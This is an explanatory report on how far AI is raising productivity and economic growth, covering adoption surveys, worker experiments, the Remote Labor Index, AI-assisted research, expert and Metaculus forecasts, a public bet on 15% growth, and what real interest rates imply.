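### How much people use AI

Far more people have tried AI than use it every day at work. In December 2026 the OECD found that less than 10% of people use it daily in their work, according to Xinhua's *La croissance mondiale devrait s'établir à 3,2% en 2026 (OCDE)* (2026). The OECD estimates that AI would add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. At the usual ratio of 1.5 points of output growth per point of productivity growth, that would add 0.3 to 0.9 points to output growth.

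Occasional use is much more common. According to the OECD (2026), 41.1% of employed people in OECD countries used generative AI (tools such as chatbots that produce text, images or code) in 2025. The share of firms using AI rose from 14.2% in 2024 to 20.2% in 2025. Rubinton and Patro (2026) report in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* that 37% of US workers were using generative AI in August 2025.

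Estimates of AI adoption by firms vary a lot with the method. The OECD cites one estimate of about 78% for the US in November 2025, but that estimate weights firms by their number of employees. A large company can count as an adopter when only a few of its staff use AI.

The share of euro-area workers using AI doubled from 26% in 2024 to 52% in 2026, according to a European Central Bank survey of about 20,000 people in 11 countries, reported in The Brussels Times' *AI makes its way into the office* (2026). The median user reported saving three hours a week, or nearly 8% of working time. If all the new users saved that much and spent the time producing more, output per hour would have risen by 26% × 8%, or about 2%, in two years.

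A gain of one percentage point a year would equal most of the EU's productivity growth in 2025. The bank's economists think some of the gain may already be visible in the statistics. But people may overestimate the time they save, or spend part of it on things that do not raise output.

Data from firms imply a smaller effect. A study of 12,000 EU companies, cited by the OECD, found that adopting AI raised output per hour by 4% in the short run. If the 6% of firms that began using AI in 2025 were of average size and saw the same gain, they would add about 0.24 percentage points to growth that year. The true figure could be higher, since large firms adopt AI sooner.

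### What customers pay for it

AI companies' revenue is growing very fast from a small base. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At an annual rate, that is $68 billion, or about 0.06% of world GDP.

Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% over the previous quarter. If it kept growing that fast, it would reach 1% of today's world GDP by about mid-2028. But growth in the quarter before had been 144%. If the quarterly growth rate halved every quarter from now on, revenue would level off below 0.1% of today's world GDP.

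Revenue is an imperfect measure of AI's effect on output. When a law firm pays for AI, the payment is one of its costs, and GDP rises only if the firm produces more or uses less of something else. Customers may get much more value than they pay for, but even if Anthropic's customers gained three dollars for every dollar they spent, the total would be less than 0.2% of world output.

### Experiments with workers

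Controlled studies can isolate AI's effect better than surveys can, because they compare similar people, or the same people, with and without AI. Their results range from large gains to small losses.

- Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. It raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced agents gained the most, while the best agents became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers.
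- Cui and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of generative AI on high-skilled work*, combined experiments at three companies with 4,867 software developers. Developers with access to an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points.
- METR, a research group that tests AI systems, gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks in projects they knew well and allowed AI on a random half. In its 2025 report, the tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers believed that it had made them 20% faster.
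- Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 beginners a set of tasks in a real laboratory. Help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed the core tasks.

The two large studies tested tools that are now several years old, so they probably understate what AI can do for similar work today. METR's programmers also used early-2025 systems. When METR repeated the experiment, it estimated in early 2026 that AI saved returning programmers 18% of their time, but the margin of error included no effect. Some programmers also held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which would make the saving look smaller than it was.

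Skilled people in METR's first experiment thought AI saved them a fifth of their time, when it actually made their work take a fifth longer. Estimates of hours saved in surveys like the European one are therefore weak evidence.

### From a task to a firm to an economy

Even an accurately measured productivity gain on one task can lead to a smaller gain in GDP. Suppose a software team spends ten weeks on each release, three writing code and seven deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and getting approval. If AI halves the writing time, a release takes eight and a half weeks, and the team can produce 18% more releases a year. If reviewers then need an extra week because there is more code to check, the gain falls to 5%.

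The firm might not sell 5% more software. It could take customers from a rival, which would raise its own sales but not the economy's output. It could also cut staff, and then the gain to GDP would depend on whether those people find other work. Soto and colleagues add that results from programming and customer service may not carry over to industries such as construction, where the work is very different.

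The OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, which draws on surveys in 14 countries, finds no sign so far that AI has widely displaced workers, although early-career and low-skilled workers appear to be at greater risk. Evidence on young workers is mixed. Karger and colleagues cite an American study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. Researchers in Denmark found a similar fall, but it was unrelated to whether employers had adopted AI.

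### The Remote Labor Index

AI's abilities have improved much faster than economic output. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), when the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

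That is a sixteenfold increase in thirteen months. American output per hour rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter.

Part of the explanation is that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 after the third quarter ended, so none of the productivity figures reflect it. The same table gives about 21% for two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Freelance projects also suit AI better than most jobs do, because the client has already described what is needed and supplied the files, and nobody has to visit a building site or persuade a colleague.

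The cost of checking matters too. Suppose that checking a finished project takes a fifth as much work as doing it, that AI itself costs almost nothing, and that a person redoes every failure from scratch. Compared with having a person do everything, the work required is then

0.2 + (1 − success rate)

At a success rate of 2.5%, trying AI first takes 18% more work than not using it. At 21% it breaks even, and at 41.3% it saves 21% of the work. At 90% it would save 70%.

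AI could therefore improve for years without affecting output and then begin to affect it quickly. In this example, the best model has only just passed the break-even point. Where mistakes are harder to spot, as in engineering or law, the success rate would have to be higher before companies saved anything. This is a good reason not to judge AI by present productivity figures, although the index covers only work that people can do remotely on a computer.

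### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If AI sped up AI research, economic growth over the next few years would be a poor guide to growth over the following fifteen. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI was writing most of the company's production code, but DeepMind's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

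If AI handled the other 12% alone and the rest took people as long as before, the same staff could make only 14% more changes. AI presumably speeds up the shared work as well. But researchers also need computing time to test their ideas, and faster coding doesn't provide more of it.

OpenAI's data, by contrast, suggest that progress in pretraining has sped up. In November the company published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first main stage of training. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Under the usual scaling laws, which relate loss to computing and data, progress should have slowed.

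This is strong evidence that progress at OpenAI has accelerated, but it does not show why. People could have found better methods or data without much help from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that AI is already speeding up research at one leading laboratory, and gives this as the main reason for moving its forecasts earlier. That estimate depends on what the researchers would have achieved without AI, which nobody can observe.

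The two companies may differ. DeepMind's position may also be changing. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said in an interview published in late November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. His remark was general, however, whereas the October report contained measurements. AI is probably already speeding up some research, but the published evidence is not enough to determine by how much.

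If pretraining loss fell seven times faster, useful abilities would not necessarily improve seven times faster. Output would be even less likely to speed up that much, because companies would have to turn better models into products and customers would have to change how they work.

### Readings that would separate the scenarios by 2030

Productivity statistics are good at detecting large changes and bad at detecting small ones. Suppose that annual US productivity growth normally has a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. For a change in the average to stand out from the noise, it should be at least twice the standard error, so the number of years of data needed is roughly

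(2 × 1.2 / change in growth)²

An extra half a percentage point of annual growth, near the top of the OECD's range, would take 23 years to confirm. An extra point would take about six years, and an extra three points would take less than a year. The figures available by 2030 will probably not show whether AI has added 0.2 points or 0.6, but they should show a move towards 7.6% growth.

The thresholds in the table are rough. The thresholds for AI's share of work and the labour share come from Korinek and colleagues' modest, substantial and extreme scenarios for 2030. The descriptions of robots come from Karger and colleagues' slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI's abilities. The other thresholds are judgements.

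| Reading | Latest | By 2030, near the baseline | By 2030, on course for 7.6% | By 2030, on course for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World growth per year, PPP weights | 3.2% | 2.5–3.5% | 5% or more | 10% or more |
| US output per hour, growth per year over three years | 2.3% a year since 2019 | 1.5–2.5% | 4–6% | 10% or more |
| AI's share of all American work | 1.4% | about 4% | about 12% | 30% or more |
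| US labour share of income | 52.7% | less than 1 point lower | about 4 points lower | about 15 points lower |
| AI companies' revenue as a share of world GDP | 0.06% for Anthropic alone | under 1% | 1–3% | 5% or more |
| Robots | – | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Wash dishes as fast as people | Can help in any home or factory |

The BLS puts the labour share at 52.7%, the lowest since its records began in 1947, but the share can fall for reasons other than automation. A further fall would be much better evidence of AI's effect if it came with fast productivity growth in the industries most exposed to AI.

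If the world were heading for stagnation, AI investment would fall back without having raised productivity much, US productivity growth would return to 1.5% or less, and Europe's would stay below 1%. A fall in investment alone would not show stagnation, since a bust could interrupt growth for a year or two even if the technology later succeeded. None of these measures would help predict a collapse caused by a war or a pandemic.

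If readings are near the baseline in 2030, world growth could still average 7.6% to 2046, but it would have to average almost 9% a year from 2030 on. Robots would then be the most important thing to watch, because automating office work alone is unlikely to raise world growth that much.

New international standards call for more detailed reporting of investment in data, software and AI, but the OECD does not expect enough countries to publish these figures for a full comparison before the early 2030s. The earliest signs of AI's effect on the economy will therefore probably come from AI companies' sales and from records of which tasks people hand over to AI.

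## What forecasters, bettors and bond markets expect

Economists expect US growth to stay near 2.5% a year. Their median forecast is below 4% even if AI progress is very rapid, while some leaders of AI companies talk of 10% or more. Most forecasts on the website Metaculus fall in between. A few people have bet large sums on a boom, at odds worth taking only if the chance of one is above 20%. Long-term interest rates give little sign that investors expect a boom.

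### The Forecasting Research Institute's survey

The most detailed evidence on experts' views comes from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 economists, employees of AI companies and AI policy researchers. Only 147 (3%) completed it, perhaps because it took eight hours on average. The final sample has 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

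Few economists replied, so those who did may differ from those who didn't. They were younger and more often European, but reweighting their answers by experience and continent barely changed the results. Reweighting can't correct for interest in AI, which probably made people more willing to spend a day on the questions. Only two of the 69 respondents came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known economists.

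Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030:

- Slow progress: AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- Moderate progress: AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Robots wash dishes as fast as people, and driverless taxis can go anywhere that people can drive.
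- Rapid progress: AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. AI counts as able to do a task only if it does it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. On average, economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 13%, and the public gave it 18%.

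| Median forecast of US GDP growth per year | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–29, overall view | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 2045–49, overall view | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 2025–29, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| 2045–49, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) |

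The ranges in brackets run from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th, so a typical economist sees a one-in-ten chance that growth in the late 2040s will exceed 7.0% if AI progress is rapid. Multiplying that by the 14% chance of rapid progress gives about 1.4%, a very rough estimate of the chance economists see of rapid AI progress bringing such growth.

These economists are still more optimistic than most official and private forecasters. They expect growth of 2.5% for 2025–29. Eight of nine other forecasts for that period are between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the ninth, from the White House budget office, is 2.8%. The two available forecasts for the late 2040s are 1.3% and 1.6%.

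The most common reason economists gave for expecting modest growth was that firms are slow to adopt new technology. In Karger and colleagues' summary, economists also mention shortages of chips and power, ageing populations, trade wars and the fact that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. If AI progress is rapid, economists expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, which would take about half a percentage point a year off growth. Output per hour would grow by 4.0% a year, faster than GDP.

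Even so, 3.5% seems low for an economy with robots that can do almost any job. Modest growth would make sense at first, because the scenario requires only that AI match the cost of human work in 2030, and in the simple growth model described earlier, machines that cost as much as people barely raise growth. By 2045–49, however, those machines would have had another fifteen years to get cheaper. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently beside the questions, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge may have kept answers too close to those rates.

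People do not always seem to connect their views of AI with their views of growth. The public expects growth of 2.4%, but Korinek and colleagues' model gives growth of 5.3% when it uses US adults' predictions about AI.

### Whether people disagree about AI or its effects

Cunningham collected fourteen forecasts published from 2023 to 2025. They put AI's contribution to annual growth at anywhere from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. Twelve are below 3 points. The other two, 18 and 30, come from models in which AI can do nearly all work. (The 30 points come from Epoch AI's GATE model, which produces world growth of 30% a year by 2035 on its default settings. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, said that this was not a personal prediction for the United States over the next ten years.)

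Cunningham concluded that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues found the opposite when they broke down the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29. Disagreement about the likelihood of each AI scenario explained 0.3% of the variation (a standard deviation of less than 0.1 percentage points of growth), while disagreement about growth within a scenario explained 16% (about 0.6 points). Almost all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty.

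Disagreement about AI progress contributes so little because these economists think AI progress will have little effect on growth. Their median forecasts for 2025–29 are 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. The probability-weighted average is 2.5%, and it would rise only to 2.8% if the chance of rapid progress rose from 14% to 50%. For someone who expected 20% growth with rapid progress, the same change would raise the average by more than six percentage points.

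The two conclusions are compatible because Cunningham compared published models, in which the modeler chooses how much work AI can do, while Karger and colleagues compared people who all had to assume the same level of AI.

The survey's scenarios were also broad. In the rapid-progress scenario, one economist might assume AI that barely fits the description, while another assumes AI that goes far beyond it. The calculation would count any resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about AI's effects. Karger and colleagues think this problem is small because respondents' written reasons suggest they understood the scenarios in similar ways. But few people with the most extreme expectations for AI took part, so the result may not apply to the dispute between economists and AI companies.

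### What has changed since the survey

AI has improved a great deal since February 2026. METR tracks the longest software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. On 20 April the record was 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Experts on the institute's regular panel expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the panel was still answering, METR announced that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

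The best score on the Remote Labor Index has also risen to 41.3% since the survey began. In the survey's slow scenario, AI can do half of one-day freelance programming jobs by 2030. The index also covers other kinds of freelance work, so the two are not directly comparable, but AI now seems to be ahead of that scenario in mental work. The rapid scenario also requires robots, which the index does not measure.

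Most forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with what AI achieved over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts less so. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, expecting within six months what took six to 18 months. These predictions were about AI's abilities, so they don't show that company leaders are good at predicting GDP.

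The institute's panel has since raised its expectations of AI's importance. On a scale where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity, experts' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 in mid-2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026, and superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Growth forecasts have moved less. When the panel answered similar questions in February 2026, it gave rapid progress a higher probability than respondents to the main survey had, but its economic forecasts were almost the same as theirs.

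In the autumn, about 80% of each group in another of the institute's surveys still thought the world would change little by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026).

In the panel's forecasts from June and July 2026, the median expert expects growth in 2050 of 5% in advanced economies and about 6% in emerging and developing ones if AI progress is rapid (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*). The median expert also sees a one-in-ten chance of at least 10% growth in advanced economies, and the same chance of at least 11% in the others.

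At current PPP weights, the two medians imply world growth of about 5.6%. If growth rose steadily from 3.2% now to that rate, it would average about 4.2% a year over the next twenty years, and output in 2046 would be nearly 2.3 times today's. The median expert therefore expects rapid AI progress to produce much less than 7.6% growth.

Growth in advanced economies rises by about three percentage points from its recent 2%. Growth in emerging economies rises by only about half as much because it starts from a higher rate, 4.4% in 2025. Some respondents thought robots could bring manufacturing back to rich countries and prevent workers in poorer ones from moving into more productive jobs.

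### What AI company leaders predict

Moll and Imas report that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested AI could push growth to about 10% to 15% a year. If advanced economies grew by 12.5%, the middle of that range, and the rest of the world stayed at 4.4%, world growth would be 7.6%. Growth would have to stay that high for all twenty years to match the benchmark.

Others in the industry go further. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that the decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people in a post to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed it. Moll and Imas take "economic doublings" to mean that output would double every year. The phrase could also mean two doublings over the decade, which would require growth of only about 15% a year.

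Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under conditions resembling a singularity, and called the prospect outlandish. US GDP was about $30 trillion in 2025, so it would have to grow 8% a year. If the $44 trillion includes inflation of 2.5% a year, real growth would be a little over 5%.

On 18 September 2026, Elon Musk guessed that AI would raise US growth from about 2% to about 4% in 2027, and perhaps further, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026). Twelve days later he predicted 2027 growth of more than 3.3%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk calls for GDP growth above 3.3% next year* (2026).

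Federal Reserve officials' median forecast for US growth in 2027 was 2.4%, according to The News International's *Elon Musk’s 2027 AI forecast* (2026). In December large banks expected 1.9% to 2.5%, down from 2.6% in 2026, because they thought AI investment would grow more slowly, the Chinese news site Ifeng reports. Economists surveyed at the end of November thought the next US recession would most likely start in 2029 or later, with a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026).

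All these industry figures stand to gain from high expectations. Anthropic and Musk's SpaceX sell AI and need investors to pay for data centres long before the returns arrive, and employees often own shares. But company leaders also see new models months before outsiders do, and their predictions about AI's abilities have been better than most. Their growth predictions also depend on how quickly hospitals, builders and governments adopt AI, which they are no better placed than outsiders to predict. Of the scenarios that Anthropic's own institute published in September, only the extreme one has US growth reaching double digits.

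### Forecasts on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast future events and build a public record of accuracy. In June 2026 its users expected world growth of 4.39% in 2030, in answer to *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030?* That is more than a percentage point above the IMF's projection for 2028–31. The other forecasts in the table come from related questions, including Metaculus' *What will real Gross World Product be in 2047* (2020) and *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022).

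| Question about the world economy | Forecast | Forecasters | Date of forecast | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2030 | 4.4% (2.9–6.0%) | 36 | June 2026 | 4.4% |
| Output in 2047, in 2020 dollars | $311 trillion | 54 | June 2026 | 2.9% or 5.4% |
| When growth will exceed 6% | January 2053 | 37 | June 2026 | over 6% |
| Growth five years after the arrival of AGI | 6.0% | 35 | June 2026 | 6.0% |
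| Highest growth rate this century | 11.3% | 52 | June 2026 | 11.3% |
| Output doubles within four years before 2050 | 43% chance | – | September 2025 | 18.9% for four years |
| Output doubles in eight years before it first doubles in two | 61% chance | 45 | September 2025 | 9.1% before 41% |
| Output doubles in four years before it first doubles in one | 57% chance | – | September 2025 | 18.9% before 100% |

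AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.

The forecast of $311 trillion for 2047 implies growth of 5.4% a year if today's output is measured at market exchange rates (roughly $104 trillion in 2020 dollars), or 2.9% a year if it is measured at PPP (roughly $170 trillion).

World output doubles in eight years if it grows 9.1% a year, in four years at 18.9%, and in two years at 41%. The 61% forecast is mainly about how an acceleration would unfold. In a gradual one, output would double over eight years before growth became fast enough to double it in two, so the forecast does not mean there is a 61% chance that growth reaches 9%.

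The 43% chance of a four-year doubling of output before 2050 is a more direct forecast of fast growth. But output could double in four years without growth averaging 7.6% a year over twenty. If the world economy grew by 3.2% a year until 2042 and then doubled in four years, growth would average 6.2% a year to 2046.

In an older version of the 2047 forecast, from February 2025, the 52 forecasters had a median of $348 trillion, but opinion varied widely. They gave a 25% chance that output would exceed $1,115 trillion, which would take growth of at least 9% a year from now on either measure, above the 7.6% benchmark. They gave a 5.4% chance of output above $100,000 trillion, which means average growth above 35%, and a 4.6% chance of output below $50 trillion, under half of what the world produces now.

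These forecasts deserve less weight than their precision implies. Each comes from a few dozen people, many of whom probably use the site because they are interested in AI. Nobody will be able to check the 2047 forecast for more than twenty years, so users have little reason to update it.

### The wager on 15% growth

In August 2026, three people bet a total of $60,000 that US output per person would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033, and two others bet $240,000 that it would not. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sets out the terms.

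| Expects 15% growth | Stake | Does not expect it | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

The fast-growth side wins if real output per person in any quarter is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. A rebound from a recession would not count on its own. If output per person fell by 10% and then grew by 15%, it would be only 3.5% above its old peak, and the bet would continue. AI systems never count as people, even if official statistics one day include them in the population. All stakes rise with inflation.

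The odds are four to one, so the two sides break even at a probability of 20%. Suppose MacAskill thinks the chance is 30%. On average, the bet is then worth

0.3 × $40,000 − 0.7 × $10,000 = $5,000

to MacAskill. If Moll thinks the chance is 5%, it is worth 0.95 × $10,000 − 0.05 × $40,000, or $7,500, to Moll. Both can therefore expect to gain. The odds mean that one side thinks 15% growth is more than 20% likely and the other thinks it is less likely than that. They do not mean that anyone considers 20% the right estimate.

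The fast-growth side of such a bet would win money in a boom, when an extra dollar would matter less to people who had become richer, and would pay if growth stayed ordinary. Someone who cares about this would want better odds, so the fast-growth bettors may think the chance is well above 20%. But MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, where money could be worth more in a boom. Either side might also accept slightly unfavourable odds to draw attention to its view.

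*A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, sides with Moll but calls the disagreement genuine. More people seem to have joined the bet since. In November, EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) described Moll as risking $80,000 to win $20,000. It named the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the fast-growth side and Robin Hanson, who modelled history as a series of growth modes, on the other.

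Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes an older bet, between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, that covers the whole world. Barnett wins if, in any year before 2043, world output or world energy use is more than 30% above its previous peak. Sanders staked $4,000 against Barnett's $1,000, the same four-to-one odds. Both stakes are in shares of a fund that tracks the US stock market, bought at July 2023 prices, so a boom in share prices would make the prize larger.

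The American bet ends too soon to show what world growth will average to 2046. A single year of 15% growth per person in the United States would add about two percentage points to world growth that year on PPP weights, so the fast-growth side could win while world growth stayed far below 7.6%. That side could also lose because the boom came in 2035, after the bet had ended.

### Why expected growth or catastrophe should raise interest rates

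Investors who buy long-term bonds are betting on the distant future. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that real interest rates, what lenders earn after inflation, would be high if investors expected AI to transform the economy, whether for better or worse.

If people expect to be several times richer in twenty years, they want to spend some of that income now. They save less and borrow more, and the interest rate rises until enough people are willing to lend. If they expect a catastrophe, they also save less, because they may not live to spend their savings, and they lend only for a higher return.

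Economists express this as

real interest rate = *ρ* + *σ* × *g* + *δ*

Here *ρ* is impatience, *g* is the growth of consumption per person, *σ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and *δ* is the chance each year that everyone dies. With impatience of 1% and *σ* equal to one, Chow and colleagues calculate that 2% growth implies a real interest rate of 3%, and 30% growth implies 31%. Real rates in their data never exceeded 5%.

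These figures assume that everyone is certain about future growth. To see how uncertainty changes them, take a bond that pays $100, adjusted for inflation, in twenty years. The values of *ρ* and *σ* stay the same, and we assume that consumption grows as fast as output per person.

| What investors expect over the next twenty years | Real interest rate on the bond |
|---|---|
| Baseline growth of 3.2% for certain | 3.5% |
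| Growth of 7.6% for certain | 7.9% |
| A 20% chance of 7.6% growth, otherwise the baseline | 4.1% |
| A 20% chance of 30% growth, otherwise the baseline | 4.6% |
| A 20% chance of extinction, otherwise the baseline | 4.6% |

The last two rows are the same because the bond is worth almost nothing to its owner after either explosive growth or extinction. After twenty years of 30% growth, people would be so rich that an extra $100 would hardly matter to them, and after extinction nobody could spend it. In both rows, investors value the bond only for the 80% chance of an ordinary future, so its price falls by a fifth. That raises the yearly return by ln(1/0.8)/20, or 1.1 percentage points.

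A 20% chance of a boom therefore cannot raise the rate by more than 1.1 points, however large the boom. A 5% chance could add at most 0.26 points, which would be very hard to distinguish from other changes in interest rates. Bond prices could show that investors confidently expect fast growth, but they cannot rule out that investors see a modest chance of it.

### Real yields and their other causes

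Long-term real rates in the United States seem to be about 2.5%. Mortgage rates are close to 7%, and banks expect core inflation of 2.4% to 2.7% at the end of 2027, Ifeng reports. Mortgage rates are usually about two percentage points higher than rates on long-term government debt, so the government would be paying roughly 5%, or 2.5% after expected inflation. The estimate is rough because mortgage lenders' margins vary.

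A rate of 2.5% is far below the 7.9% that would match a confident expectation of 7.6% growth, and below even the 3.5% that the formula gives for the baseline. The formula tends to overstate rates, though, because it leaves out people's desire to save for bad times and hold safe assets. Changes in real rates may therefore be more informative than their level.

Real rates have risen a lot since 2021, when inflation-protected US government bonds yielded less than zero. If the rise has been 2.5 percentage points and AI caused all of it, the calculation used for the table implies that investors see about a 40% chance of explosive growth or extinction within twenty years. But much of the rise came in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, while central banks were raising interest rates to fight inflation.

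Inflation is still a problem, and most economists expect the Federal Reserve to raise its rate two or three more times in the next four months, according to Ifeng. Government borrowing could also raise interest rates. In one S&P Global (2026) scenario, budget deficits lead investors to demand a higher return for holding long-term debt. The AI boom could raise rates too, even if nobody expects faster growth, because companies building data centres compete with other borrowers for the same savings.

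The pattern of yields could help separate these causes. If central banks were responsible, short-term rates should rise more than long-term ones. Worries about deficits should raise yields most for heavily indebted governments. An expected boom in the 2030s should raise real rates for that decade in many countries at once, even those with low debts and stable prices.

Expected growth may not raise interest rates if most of the gains go to a few people. Workers who expect to lose their jobs to AI have a reason to save more now, which pushes rates down. Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought rapid AI progress would lower labour's share of US income to 45% by 2050, so many savers might not expect to share fully in the growth.

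Companies are investing as if they expect much larger gains. *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (Knowledge at Wharton, September 2026) warned that productivity might have to nearly triple for $1 trillion of AI investment to pay off. Tripling would take growth of 7.6% a year for fifteen years, or 3.7% a year for thirty. Shareholders may accept a small chance of success if the potential return is large enough, so this spending does not mean they consider the boom likely.

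Bond investors may also be wrong. Someone who expected much higher real rates could profit by selling long-term bonds now and buying them back later at a lower price. But if the boom were ten years away, the position might lose money for most of that time, and few funds would let a trader hold it that long. Prices of twenty-year bonds may therefore reflect investors' views of the next few years more than their views of 2046.
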